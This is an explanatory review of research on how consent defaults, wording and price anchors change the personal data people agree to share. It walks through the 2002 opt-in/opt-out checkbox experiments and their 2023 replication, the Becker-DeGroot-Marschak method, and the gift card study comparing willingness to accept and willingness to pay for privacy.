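# How defaults and presentation change the personal data people agree to share

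## Defaults, frames and the measurement of what privacy is worth

Websites, apps and public bodies ask permission to collect much of the personal data they gather, and the answers depend partly on how they ask. For more than two decades, researchers have presented the same request in different ways, changing which box is ticked or which prices appear on the screen, and counted how many people agree to share. The economist Tesary Lin notes in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (2021) that privacy laws from the European Union to California and Brazil now include consent requirements. If presentation alone can turn a "no" into a "yes", it matters how often that happens and how anyone could tell.

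### One question in three forms

A social network might ask a user, "May we share your posts with advertisers?" and give her a "yes" box, a "no" box and a "continue" button. The network can tick "yes" in advance, so that a user who clicks straight through shares her posts, or tick "no", so that her posts stay private. It can also leave both boxes empty and require her to choose one before she continues.

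The *default* is what happens if the user does nothing. When "yes" is already ticked, the network uses an *opt-out default*, and the user must act to refuse sharing. When "no" is already ticked, it uses an *opt-in default*, and the user must act to share. The version with two empty boxes is an *active choice*.

These names are easy to get backwards. An "opt-out default" means that the user starts in the scheme and has to opt out, though it sounds as if she starts outside it. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2024), which reports an experiment with Facebook users, reverses the two labels in one screenshot caption but uses them correctly in the text.

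A form can also set a default without a pre-ticked box. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an organ donation form that reads "If you want to be an organ donor, please check here". Adding "don't" before "want" makes people donors by default, though the box still starts empty.

Defaults are part of *choice architecture*, the way options are presented to a person who must choose, including their order, their wording and the number of clicks each one takes. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever arranges these things a choice architect, and they point out that every choice architect has to set a default, since some rule must settle what happens to people who do nothing. The only way around this is to require an answer, but people often find a forced choice a nuisance and would rather have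 a sensible setting chosen for them.

In one of their cases, the No Child Left Behind Act obliged American school districts to give military recruiters students' names, addresses and telephone numbers, but let families object. The district of Fairport, New York, read the law as permitting an opt-in default and withheld students' details unless their parents agreed to share them. The Departments of Defense and Education wrote to school districts that the law required them to share the details unless parents objected. Parents had the same two options under either reading. Both sides fought over the default because they expected it to determine whether most students' details were shared.

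A *frame* is one way of presenting a choice whose options and consequences stay the same. Standard economics describes a choice by the set of available options, A. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) model frames formally by adding a second element, f, which stands for anything the chooser can observe that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. A framing effect occurs when a person picks different options from the same A under different frames.

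One of their examples models a default as a bonus β added to the value u of the preselected option. Suppose a user values keeping her posts private at 5 and sharing them at 4, and the bonus is 2. She refuses to share if nothing is preselected, and by a wider margin if "no" is preselected. If "yes" is preselected, sharing scores 4 + 2 = 6 and she shares. A second user who also values sharing at 4 but values privacy at 8 refuses in all three versions. In this model, a default changes the decision only for people whose values for the two options differ by less than the bonus.

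Salant and Rubinstein also warn that information a sensible person would use in judging the options is not a frame. If the network asks for ten years of posts instead of one month, or sells the posts to an insurer, it has made a different request, so a different answer can be explained without psychology.

### Why people keep the default

Default effects are common. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults from 35 articles, on subjects that included health, shopping and the environment. When the decision was a plain yes or no, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely, and in two comparisons preselecting the option lowered its uptake. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) sets out three explanations for default effects, which most later work has used in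 some form.

The simplest explanation is effort. Changing a setting takes clicks, and working out what one wants takes thought, which may be the greater burden. Inattention also fits this explanation, since someone who never notices the ticked box spends no effort on it. If effort is the cause, a default should have a stronger effect when the alternative takes more steps, and a weaker one when the stakes are high enough to justify a minute's thought. If the effect stays strong at high stakes, people are not matching their effort to the importance of the decision. Dinner and colleagues recommend making it easy to switch and setting the default to whatever people would choose if there were none.

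People may also read the default as a recommendation. A new employee enrolled automatically in a pension plan may reasonably suppose that someone competent thought it a good idea. In experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, found that default effects arise partly because the choice of default reveals the attitude of whoever chose it. On this account, a pre-ticked "yes" from a trusted hospital should persuade more people than the same tick from an advertising company, and a user who suspects the company's motives may take the tick as a warning. The effect should also shrink if whoever sets the default says it is not meant as advice.

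This explanation also makes it harder to classify defaults as frames. A default that carries honest and useful advice is relevant to a rational assessment, so following it is not a mistake. Whether a pre-ticked box is merely a frame therefore depends partly on whether whoever ticked it was trying to serve the user's interests.

The remaining explanation is that people treat the default as a reference point. They judge changes against it, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of equal size. A user whose posts start out private sees sharing them as giving up privacy. If her posts start out shared, she sees making them private as giving up the benefits of sharing, such as ads that match her tastes. Dinner and colleagues propose that people first think of reasons to keep the default, which makes it harder to recall reasons to leave it. The effect should therefore persist even when switching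 takes a single click and nobody takes the default for advice. It should fade if people have to consider reasons for the other option first, which Dinner and colleagues confirmed in an experiment on light bulbs.

All three can operate at once, but they imply different things about a "yes" under an opt-out default. If the user never saw the box, the company learns nothing about her wishes from her "yes". If she followed an implied recommendation, her "yes" is only as good as that advice. If the starting point shaped her reasons, she does in a sense prefer to share, though the company helped create that preference. Whether any of these counts as legal consent is a separate question.

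### Putting a price on data

Whether someone agrees to share data shows her preference but not how strong it is, so researchers measure its strength in money. *Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the lowest payment for which a person will give up data. *Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most she will pay to keep the data private. Both concern the same data, but a seller starts with her privacy and a buyer starts without it. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, WTA should be higher than WTP.

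Lin's 2021 paper separates two components of the price people put on their personal data. The intrinsic component is a taste for privacy itself: people dislike being watched even when they have nothing to hide. The instrumental component is the money a person expects to lose once a company has the data, through a more expensive insurance policy or a missed discount, for example. In her model, a person shares when the payment exceeds the sum of the two. Someone who puts the discomfort at $10 and expects to lose $26 through worse offers will sell for anything above $36. A change in what the company does with the data justifies a change in the second figure, but a change only in which box is ticked by default gives the person no reason to revise either.

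Asking people to name their price does not work well. A seller who thinks she is bargaining will name a high figure, and one who thinks the money is imaginary may name anything. The *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method*, published in 1964, removes the bargaining. The seller states the lowest price she would take, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at or above her price, she sells and receives the offer. If it is below, nothing changes hands. Her stated price therefore determines whether she sells, but not how much she is paid if she does.

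Suppose a woman values her Facebook posts at $36 and types $36. If the computer draws $42, she sells at $42 and comes out $6 ahead. If it draws $33, there is no sale, which keeps her from selling for $3 less than the posts are worth to her. The table shows how she would have fared if she had typed a higher or lower amount.

| Computer's offer | She types $25 | She types $36 (the truth) | She types $45 |
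|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | No sale | No sale | No sale |
| $33 | Sells, loses $3 | No sale | No sale |
| $42 | Sells, gains $6 | Sells, gains $6 | No sale, misses a $6 gain |
| $60 | Sells, gains $24 | Sells, gains $24 | Sells, gains $24 |

If she types $45, the outcome changes only when the offer falls between $36 and $45, and she then misses a sale she would have liked. If she types $25, the outcome changes only when the offer falls between $25 and $36, and she is then committed to a sale she will regret. Neither bluff leaves her better off at any offer, so the procedure is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that a truthful answer serves the respondent best.

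People find the rule hard to grasp at first, so many experiments use a *multiple price list*, a table of yes-or-no offers at rising prices. The table might offer a person $10 to share their posts, then $20, $30 and $40. If they switch from no at $30 to yes at $40, their WTA is between those amounts.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain combined the two methods. Participants went through a price list, then either typed an exact figure or ticked a statement that they would not share at any price. An earlier draft of the paper (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) reprints the instructions. Participants read the question "Would you be willing to share more data with us and advertisers?" and an explanation that the computer had already picked a price. Those who asked for more than this price would keep their data and get no money. Those who asked for less would download their data, send it in and receive the computer's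 price. Before the real questions, everyone practised by selling an imaginary gift card worth $14.50. Anyone who gave another figure saw an error message and an explanation of why giving the card's true value would have paid better.

The prices in such a list can act as a frame. Some participants saw offers from $0 to $50 and others saw offers from $50 to $100, a range called the *price anchor*. The computer drew its offer from between $0 and $95 for both groups, and everybody could type a figure outside the range on the screen. The researchers had participants practise this, with the low-list group selling a $60 card and the high-list group typing $40. Since the list did not affect what anyone could earn, a gap between the two groups' valuations is a framing effect in the strict sense.

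Incentive compatibility makes the truth the best answer, but it does not make small departures from the truth expensive. If every offer between $0 and $95 is equally likely, the woman who types $45 instead of $36 loses about 43 cents on average, and typing $25 costs her about 64 cents. Lin and Strulov-Shlain carried out the exchange with a probability of 2%, which reduces the expected loss to roughly a cent and gives people little reason to think hard about their answer. Above $95 there is no incentive to be accurate, because a person who types $100 and a person who types $10,000 will both certainly keep their data.

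There is evidence that these limits matter in practice. In the experiment reported in *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, sellers' stated prices shifted with the upper limit of the range from which the offer was drawn, although under the rule that limit should make no difference to an honest seller. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a growing body of similar findings for WTP. It also describes a common interpretation of them, that the procedure itself briefly changes what people want, so respondents truthfully report a value that has changed.

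### Isolating the effect of a frame

Suppose one website preselects "yes" and 80% of its visitors share, while another preselects "no" and 30% share. This difference is weak evidence that the default matters, because the sites may also attract different people, ask for different data or have different reputations. *Random assignment* removes these other explanations. The researcher makes the same request to one pool of people and randomly chooses which version each person sees. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, income, concern for privacy and everything else, measured or not. Any difference between their answers beyond what chance would produce then comes from the frame.

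Lin and Strulov-Shlain randomly assigned 5,028 Facebook users to six groups, one for each combination of three defaults and two price ranges. Their recruitment advertisement did not mention the study's specific topic, because people who guard their data closely might have stayed away from a study about selling it. Random assignment would not have corrected for their absence, because it makes the groups comparable with one another but not necessarily representative of the public.

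Because each participant sees only one version, the experiment also can't identify who would have answered differently under another frame, only how much the group's answers shifted overall.

Studies also differ in whether participants' answers have consequences. In a hypothetical study, people say what they would do but share no data. Such studies are cheap and can cover almost any situation, but respondents can claim attitudes they wouldn't act on, and researchers still dispute how far to trust the results. In studies with real stakes, at least some participants hand over data and collect money, as the lottery winners did in the Facebook study. Field evidence comes from people who face a real consent screen in ordinary life, and it is the best guide to what such screens do. However, outsiders can seldom randomize a company's interface, and click records show how many people agreed but not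 how much they cared.

For default effects in general, the setting of a study may matter less than feared. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested whether results differed between field and laboratory experiments, and whether a real financial consequence changed the effect. Neither factor explained a significant part of the variation. This offers some reassurance about the direction of laboratory findings, but it is a poor reason to apply an exact percentage from an experiment to a live website. Lin and Strulov-Shlain present their study as a proof of concept and explicitly do not claim that its precise numbers apply in other settings.

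### The data supply curve

Once each person in a group has named a price for their data, the researcher can plot a *data supply curve*, which shows the share of people willing to sell at $10, at $20 and so on. The curve keeps information that an average loses, including the share of people who refuse to sell at any price and so have no finite valuation to average.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people are asked to sell their data. When "no" is preselected, nine of them value it at $5, $15, $25, $35, $45, $55, $70, $90 and $150, and the tenth will not sell at all. Suppose also that preselecting "yes" lowers each of these nine valuations by a fifth.

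| Price offered | Share willing, "no" preselected (opt-in default) | Share willing, "yes" preselected (opt-out default) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | 10% |
| $20 | 20% | 30% |
| $30 | 30% | 40% |
| $40 | 40% | 50% |
| $50 | 50% | 60% |
| $60 | 60% | 70% |
| $80 | 70% | 80% |
| $100 | 80% | 80% |

Economists draw a supply curve with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal one, so the opt-out default shifts it to the right. At an offer of $40, the company gets data from five people under the opt-out default and four under the opt-in default. To sign up half the group, it must offer $36 under the opt-out default and $45 under the opt-in default. The two curves could instead cross if a frame led some people to ask for less and annoyed others into refusing at any price.

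The fifth person in the example values her data at $36 under one default and $45 under the other. She could be the woman who typed $36 above, and the selling rule would have rewarded her for honesty under either default. Lin and Strulov-Shlain write this as ṽ = f(v₀; θ), where ṽ is the valuation a person expresses, θ is the choice architecture she faces, and v₀ is the valuation she would have without any frame. Researchers can measure ṽ under as many frames as they like, but nobody, including the person herself, observes v₀. An active choice, with no box ticked, would add a third column to the table, but the valuations in it would also depend on a frame.

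## The pre-ticked box: the 2002 opt-in and opt-out experiments and their replication

*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports the best-known experiments on consent defaults. The researchers asked people who had just completed an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to more surveys. European law already required websites to use an opt-in default for personal data, while most American sites used an opt-out default, and the researchers wanted to know whether this difference changed people's answers.

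### Four versions of one checkbox

In the first experiment, 277 members of a panel of web users each saw one of four checkboxes, chosen at random. The label read either "Notify me about more health surveys" or "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and the box started out either empty or ticked.

| Label | Box at the start | If the person does nothing | Agreed to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
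| "Notify me" | Empty | No contact (opt-in default) | 48.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Empty | Contact (opt-out default) | 96.3% |
| "Notify me" | Ticked | Contact (opt-out default) | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Ticked | No contact (opt-in default) | 69.2% |

Websites typically used the two forms with empty boxes, and the opt-out version got twice as many agreements as the opt-in version. Small print does not explain the gap. The researchers note in a short account for *On Site*, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that the question appeared in the same large type as the rest of the form.

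Inattention, the obvious explanation, cannot account for all four results if a fixed share of participants ignored the question. Suppose about half never looked at the box, and nearly everyone else wanted to be contacted. That would explain why 48% and 96% agreed to contact when the boxes were empty. But the same half would also overlook a ticked box, so agreement should have been about 96% when "Notify me" was ticked and about 48% when "Do NOT notify me" was ticked. The actual figures were 73.8% and 69.2%.

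Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tick alerted some people that they were making a decision. On average, about 48% of people changed a ticked box, compared with about 26% who changed an empty one, which fits this idea. On this account, inattention still matters, but how inattentive people are depends on how the box looks.

The table can also be read differently. Among people who saw "Notify me", the opt-out default raised agreement by 26 points, from 48.2% to 73.8%. Among those who saw "Do NOT notify me", it raised agreement by 27 points, from 69.2% to 96.3%. The negative wording added another 21 to 23 points under either default. With empty boxes, the effects of the default and the wording added up to the 48-point gap. With ticked boxes, they worked in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. If this is right, the default accounts for only a little over half of the famous doubling.

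An experiment with a checkbox can't show which reading is correct, because the label and the default together determine whether the box starts ticked.

### Separating the wording from the default

The second experiment removed this problem by replacing the checkbox with two buttons, "Yes" and "No". The researchers preselected "Yes", "No" or neither under each label, and showed the six resulting versions to 235 people from the same panel. If neither button was preselected and someone skipped the question, the form displayed it again, so these versions required an active choice.

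| Label | Opt-in default | Active choice | Opt-out default |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

The table's rows differ in wording and its columns in default. Switching the default from opt-in to opt-out raised agreement by 29 points under the positive label and 33 under the negative one. The negative label lowered agreement by 12 to 18 points. Johnson and colleagues found no significant interaction, meaning the default had about the same effect under both labels.

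In the checkbox experiment, however, agreement was *higher* with the negative label. This reversal makes a general effect of negative wording hard to believe, and it lends some support to the idea that the ticks themselves caused the difference between the checkbox conditions. With the buttons, people had to answer "No" to "Do NOT notify me" to accept contact. The double negative probably confused some of them, which may also have affected the results.

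The active-choice groups agreed to be contacted at nearly the same rate as the opt-out groups, and the small differences were not statistically significant. This is probably because most participants wanted the invitations. They had just volunteered for one survey, and future ones offered prizes. Preselecting contact could therefore add few people, while preselecting no contact lost many who would otherwise have agreed. For a request that most people dislike, the active-choice rate could just as easily be close to the opt-in rate.

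Wording also affected the answers when neither option was preselected. The two labels produced participation rates of 88.5% and 70.8%, and the data don't show which is closer to what people wanted. Johnson and colleagues still recommend making people choose, because they say it reduces the effect of mental laziness, but they don't say which wording to use.

They also checked whether education or years of internet use reduced these effects, and found no sign that either did. But the second experiment had about 39 people in each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

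### The 2023 replication

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the second experiment in *Defaults versus framing* (2023), with 1,920 Americans, about eight times the original number. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone answered a question about organ donation and some questions about their health, then saw one of the six versions of the survey invitation.

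| Label | Opt-in default | Active choice | Opt-out default |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 88.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 33.6% | 25.3% | 27.6% |

With the two labels combined, 61.1% agreed under the opt-in default and 60.5% under the opt-out default. The *odds ratio* was 0.95. This is the number of people who agree for each person who refuses in one group, divided by the same figure for the other group, so a value of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 1.27, which is consistent with only a small default effect in either direction. The wording had a much larger effect, with 91.7% agreeing under the positive label and 28.9% under the negative one, an odds ratio of about 27.

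Chandrashekar and colleagues also report a default odds ratio of 0.75, but this applies only to the negative label, for which the 2002 figure was 4.31. Under the positive label, the percentages imply an odds ratio of about 1.7, compared with about 5.5 in 2002. The replication therefore found a default effect under the positive label, but the effect was 4.5 percentage points and came from an analysis that the researchers had not preregistered.

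The same participants did show a default effect on organ donation. The question, taken from a 2003 experiment by Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, asked them to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. Of those who started as non-donors, 62.5% chose to be donors, compared with 73.5% of those who started as donors and 69.7% of those who made an active choice. The effect replicated, but the gap between the two defaults was only 11 percentage points (odds ratio 1.67). In the 2003 experiment it was 40 points, with figures of 42% and 82% (odds ratio 5.93).

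In their replication, Chandrashekar and colleagues write that the 2002 study found no effect of wording, but Johnson and colleagues reported a statistically significant one. The replicators' odds ratio of 1.86 for this effect matches the difference between the two opt-in groups alone (59.9% against 44.2%), so it leaves out most of the participants.

FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed and one mixed replication of the 2002 study. These are two versions of the same paper, so the failure to replicate does not rest on several independent attempts.

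### Why the default effect disappeared

The small original sample partly explains why the original effect was larger than the replication's. With 39 people per version, one person's answer moves a percentage by about two and a half points, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate effects. The confidence interval around the original odds ratio of 4.31 runs from 1.62 to 11.46, so the true effect could have been much smaller than it looked. But the replication's interval for the same comparison ends at 1.05, so the two intervals don't overlap. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation for the 2002 result, because the checkbox experiment had found a default effect of similar size in a separate group of people.

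An important difference between the two panels is that Mechanical Turk workers earn money from surveys, so for them, hearing about more surveys means hearing about more paid work. In Salant and Rubinstein's model, a default changes the decision only for people who are close to indifferent, and few people are likely to be indifferent when 93% accept the invitation. This would explain the small effect under the positive label.

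It does not explain the results under the negative label, where the wording of the replication matters. Just before the label, participants read a question asking whether they would be interested in hearing about other surveys, followed by "If yes, we will contact you". The label itself read "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" and had the buttons "Yes" and "No". Anyone who was interested but skimmed past the "NOT" would click "Yes" to answer the first question and be recorded as refusing.

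A second test in the same study makes this more plausible. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked 966 of the participants, in the same format, whether they wanted information about organ donation. This time 24.9% agreed under the positive label and 64.6% under the negative one. The researchers explain the reversal with a theory that people need stronger reasons to choose a positively worded option, so positive wording raises agreement to attractive offers and lowers it for unattractive ones.

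A simpler explanation would be that many participants misread the question. If three quarters of them overlooked the "NOT" in both tests, agreement to the survey invitations would fall from 91.7% to about 29%, and agreement to the organ donation information would rise from 24.9% to about 63%. Both figures are within two points of the actual results. This is a conjecture, because nobody asked the participants how they had read the question. If it is right, the large wording effect came more from a confusing form than from what people wanted.

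However, misreading the label can't explain why the default effect didn't appear under the negative label. A default should draw participants towards the preselected button whatever they think the label means. Under the negative label, 66% of people chose "Yes" when it was preselected, and 72% chose it when "No" was preselected. That difference is too small to be sure of, but it is the opposite of what a default effect would produce.

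The order of the tasks could have mattered too. Two thirds of the participants had just read a passage telling them their default donor status, which may have made them notice the preselected button in the second task. Chandrashekar and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they assigned people to the second task at random, but random assignment would not remove the effect if the first task had made all six groups more alert.

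Low stakes do not explain the disagreement well, because the stakes were low in both studies and the effort explanation predicts stronger default effects for trivial questions. The organ donation question stated the default in words and attributed it to the state, while the survey question only showed a preselected button. People who treat defaults as recommendations therefore had much more evidence of a recommendation in the organ donation question. No one has tested whether this difference explains why only one of the effects replicated.

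The 2002 results are still good evidence that a default can change consent by a large amount, but they are a poor basis for predicting a 30-point change on another form with other people. The request was also mild, since participants who said yes agreed to receive invitations and disclosed nothing sensitive.

### When the request involves personal accounts

Lai and Hui (2004), in *Opting-In or Opting-Out on the Internet*, tested defaults on people signing up for actual websites. They built two community sites and had 32 students register on both. One site preselected all the topics on which members could receive news and promotions, and the other preselected none. Students chose about three fewer topics on average when none were preselected.

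The gap was smaller among the more privacy-conscious half of the students, who chose 4.1 topics on one site and 1.9 on the other. The other half chose 6.3 and 2.4. Lai and Hui conclude that defaults matter less to people who worry about privacy. But each half had only 16 students, and their answers varied widely, so the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

A much larger study reused the four checkboxes from 2002 for a riskier request. Anaraky, Knijnenburg and Risius (2020), in *Exacerbating Mindless Compliance*, had 1,084 people log in to their own Facebook accounts to try an app that supposedly recognized faces. Participants practised on sample photos and saw the app label other photos without error. They had also named three friends. For each friend, the app claimed to have found between 5 and 15 photos of the two together and asked for permission to tag the participant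 and the friend. The app was fake and tagged nobody, but participants learned this only afterwards.

The odds of agreeing to be tagged were 2.4 times as high when tagging was the default, and about twice as high when the label read "Automatically tag me in those photos" instead of "Do NOT automatically tag me in those photos". Agreement was lowest, at 19%, when the box next to the negative label was already ticked, and highest, at 49%, when the box next to the positive label was. In 2002, agreement had been highest when the box next to a negative label started empty, and only the default's effect was in the same direction in both studies.

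Anaraky and colleagues also varied a note next to the request. Some participants read that 3% or 97% of others had accepted, some read that tagging would strengthen their friendships or might embarrass their friends, and some saw no note. Without a note, the default raised the odds of agreement by a factor of only 1.16, which was not statistically significant. Notes about other people's choices made the default effect about twice as strong, and notes about consequences made it nearly three times as strong, whether they argued for or against tagging. The researchers infer that people treated the presence of a note as a reason to accept the default and did not weigh what it said. If so, adding information may not reduce default effects. But only about a fifth of the participants saw no note, so the estimate for that group is imprecise.

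In their pilot study, they asked 50 people to let the app tag all their photos and all their friends' photos. None agreed, including those who had to act to refuse, which suggests a limit to what defaults can do.

### Allow or prohibit, keep or delete

Adding a "not" is only one way to change the wording of a choice. In *Format vs. Content*, Samat and Acquisti (2017) compared privacy notices that asked people whether to "allow" disclosure of their information with notices that asked whether to "prohibit" it. People disclosed less under "prohibit". The difference was small when disclosure carried little risk and grew when the researchers raised the risk. This is evidence against the idea that people see through presentation when the stakes are high.

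Some researchers use "positive" and "negative" in a different sense, to describe the stated consequences of a choice. Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023), in *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, showed 848 people permission requests from an imaginary navigation app, so all the choices were hypothetical. One version stated that accepting would improve their experience, another that declining would make it worse, and a third gave no consequence. The wording made a difference only when the purpose of the request was hard to understand. For those requests, the threat of a worse experience increased acceptance, while the promise of a better one reduced it, possibly because it made people suspicious.

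The choice of verb also matters after a company has collected the data. Kumar, Miller and Milne (2026), in *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape*, had 70 students answer 23 questions of varying sensitivity. They then asked some students whether to delete the answers and others whether to keep them. When the recipient was the school's administration, 24 of the 28 students asked about deleting shared their answers, compared with 8 of the 29 asked about keeping. For parents, the figures were 32 of 35 and 5 of 31. The difference was not significant for health care professionals or academic researchers.

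Kumar and colleagues argue that a request to keep data reminds people that someone else controls it, which makes them feel vulnerable. The result may also be a default effect, because "Shall we delete this?" suggests that the data will stay unless the person objects, while "May we keep this?" suggests that it will be deleted.

Telling people that they can change their minds later can also reduce what they share, even though generous return policies encourage purchases. In three studies reported in *The impact of reversibility on the decision to disclose personal information*, Peer and Acquisti (2016) found that people disclosed less when they read that they could revise their answers later than when they read nothing on the subject. Reading that they could *not* revise them also reduced disclosure. Either statement led people to treat the information as more sensitive.

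Chandrashekar and colleagues tested for a related effect in their organ donation question by telling half of one sample that consent would expire after three years. Of those told this, 70.3% agreed to be donors, compared with 65.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

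## Selling data and paying to protect it: the gift card experiment

Refusing a survey invitation or a photo tag is free. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), protecting their data cost participants $2. Some had to give up $2 they already had, while others had to turn down an extra $2.

### The same two cards

Over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants asked women entering two clothing stores to complete a short survey about spending money. The survey was a pretext for handing out gift cards as the women left. One kind of card held $10, and the researchers promised not to link the shopper's name to her purchases. The other held $12, and the researchers told her they would link them. The assistants called each woman by name to emphasize this difference, but they avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked", which might have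 revealed the purpose of the study.

Some shoppers received one card and could then swap it for the other. The rest started without a card and chose from a sheet that described both.

| Starting point | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% (37 of 71) |
| No card, anonymous card listed first | 42.2% (35 of 83) |
| No card, tracked card listed first | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
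| Held the tracked $12 card | 9.7% (6 of 62) |

Another group chose between a tracked card worth $10 and an anonymous card worth $12. Nearly all (95.7%) took the $12 card, so the shoppers evidently understood the offers.

Fixed privacy valuations can't explain the results in the table. If each shopper had a settled value for keeping her purchases anonymous, anyone who valued it at more than $2 would choose the anonymous card, whether that meant declining an extra $2 or giving up $2 she already had. Anyone who valued it at less would choose the tracked card. Even if these values varied widely between shoppers, random assignment should put about the same proportion of high valuers in every group, so similar proportions should choose the anonymous card. Instead, 52% chose it in one group and 10% in another.

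Standard economics allows a small gap between what people accept to sell something and what they pay to buy it, because someone who already owns it is slightly richer than someone who has to buy it. Acquisti and colleagues designed the choice to rule out this explanation too. A shopper who kept her anonymous $10 card and a shopper who swapped a $12 card for one both left the mall with the same thing.

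If holding a card never pushed anyone towards the other one, the figures imply that about 10% of shoppers would choose anonymity and 48% would choose the extra $2, whichever card they started with. The remaining 42% would keep the card they were given. Effort is unlikely to explain why they would keep it, since both bins of cards were within arm's reach.

Part of the gap may come from reading order, because shoppers who started with a card also read about that card first. Among those who started with no card, listing the anonymous card first raised the share who chose it by about 15 points, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). If reading order alone makes a 15-point difference, it accounts for more than a third of the 42-point gap.

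A cleaner test of ownership compares shoppers who read about the same card first, some of whom already held it. Holding the anonymous card raised the share of shoppers choosing it from 42.2% to 52.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Holding the tracked card lowered the share choosing the anonymous one from 26.7% to 9.7%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people are reluctant to pay for privacy they lack than that they are reluctant to give up privacy they have.

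A later, larger field experiment supports the order effect. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of MIT students choosing a digital wallet. The random order of the featured wallets affected which one the students adopted, and their choices often conflicted with what they had said about privacy.

### How far apart the two prices are

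Acquisti and colleagues converted their results into prices by assuming that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing. On this assumption, people would accept an average of $1.04 to give up anonymity (WTA) and pay an average of $0.19 to gain it (WTP). The ratio of about 5.5 is well above the average of 2.9 that an earlier review found for ordinary private goods. But no shopper stated a price, so the ratio only compares the shares of each group that took the anonymous card. An offer of $1 or $5 might have produced a different ratio.

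The researchers also wrote that no earlier study of privacy valuations had explicitly compared the two prices, but *When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007) had already studied both.

Winegar and Sunstein's *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019) found a much wider gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would demand $80, 16 times as much, to allow access to it. Respondents also demanded considerably more when the researchers mentioned health data than when they mentioned demographic data.

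The survey answers were hypothetical, and nobody paid $5 or collected $80. Respondents could ask for any amount without losing a sale, but their incomes limited what they could offer to pay. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap, and the gift card experiment is better evidence that a gap exists when real money changes hands.

The choice of measure can still decide a policy argument, because one side can cite the $5 to argue that people care little about privacy and the other can cite the $80 to argue that they care a lot. Winegar and Sunstein advise policymakers to give little or no weight to either figure unless people's biases and lack of information have been addressed first.

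### Why people ask for more than they would pay

Acquisti and colleagues favour *loss aversion* as the explanation, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. If losses count double, a shopper holding the anonymous card weighs twice the value of her privacy against a gain of $2, so she keeps the card if she values privacy at more than $1. A shopper holding the tracked card weighs the value of privacy against a loss of $2 that feels like $4, so she swaps only if she values privacy at more than $4. Anyone who values privacy at between $1 and $4 keeps the card she starts with.

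People may also feel entitled to privacy and object to trading it at all. Acquisti and colleagues cite the marketing professor Shane Frederick's suggestion that sellers ask for a lot to signal that "their dignity is not for sale", and that buyers offer little because they reject the idea that they should have to buy privacy. *Taboo and Technology* (Nielsen, 2024) similarly connects resistance to data sales with taboo.

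Loss aversion should raise the price people ask, whereas a taboo should make some of them refuse to name one. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* provides some evidence of refusals. In the research it summarizes, many people declined to put a price on data, and they were no more willing to do so when the people described by the data were offered a share of the profits. Who profits also seems to matter, since *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports that people share less and ask for more when the recipient can make money by passing the data on. Neither the larger number of parties with access nor any difference in perceived risk explained this reluctance.

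Strategic answers could explain part of the survey gap, since people may treat a question about their lowest price as the start of a negotiation. They can't explain the gift card results, because the assistants made one fixed offer that shoppers could not improve by holding out.

Uncertainty about harm could discourage people both from selling their data and from paying to protect it. A shopper who thinks tracking might cost her nothing or might cost her $50 has no good way to judge a $2 deal of either kind. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) argues from an online field experiment that uncertainty about risk drives many privacy decisions that look inconsistent.

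If uncertainty matters, better information should change people's valuations. Collis, Sen and Wu (2022), in *Demand for Privacy from Data Brokers*, gave some participants personalized information about how much of their data was already exposed. About 25% of them revised their valuations, compared with 15% to 16% of the control group, and the information tended to lower valuations. But most people did not revise their valuations, so a lack of facts can be only part of the explanation.

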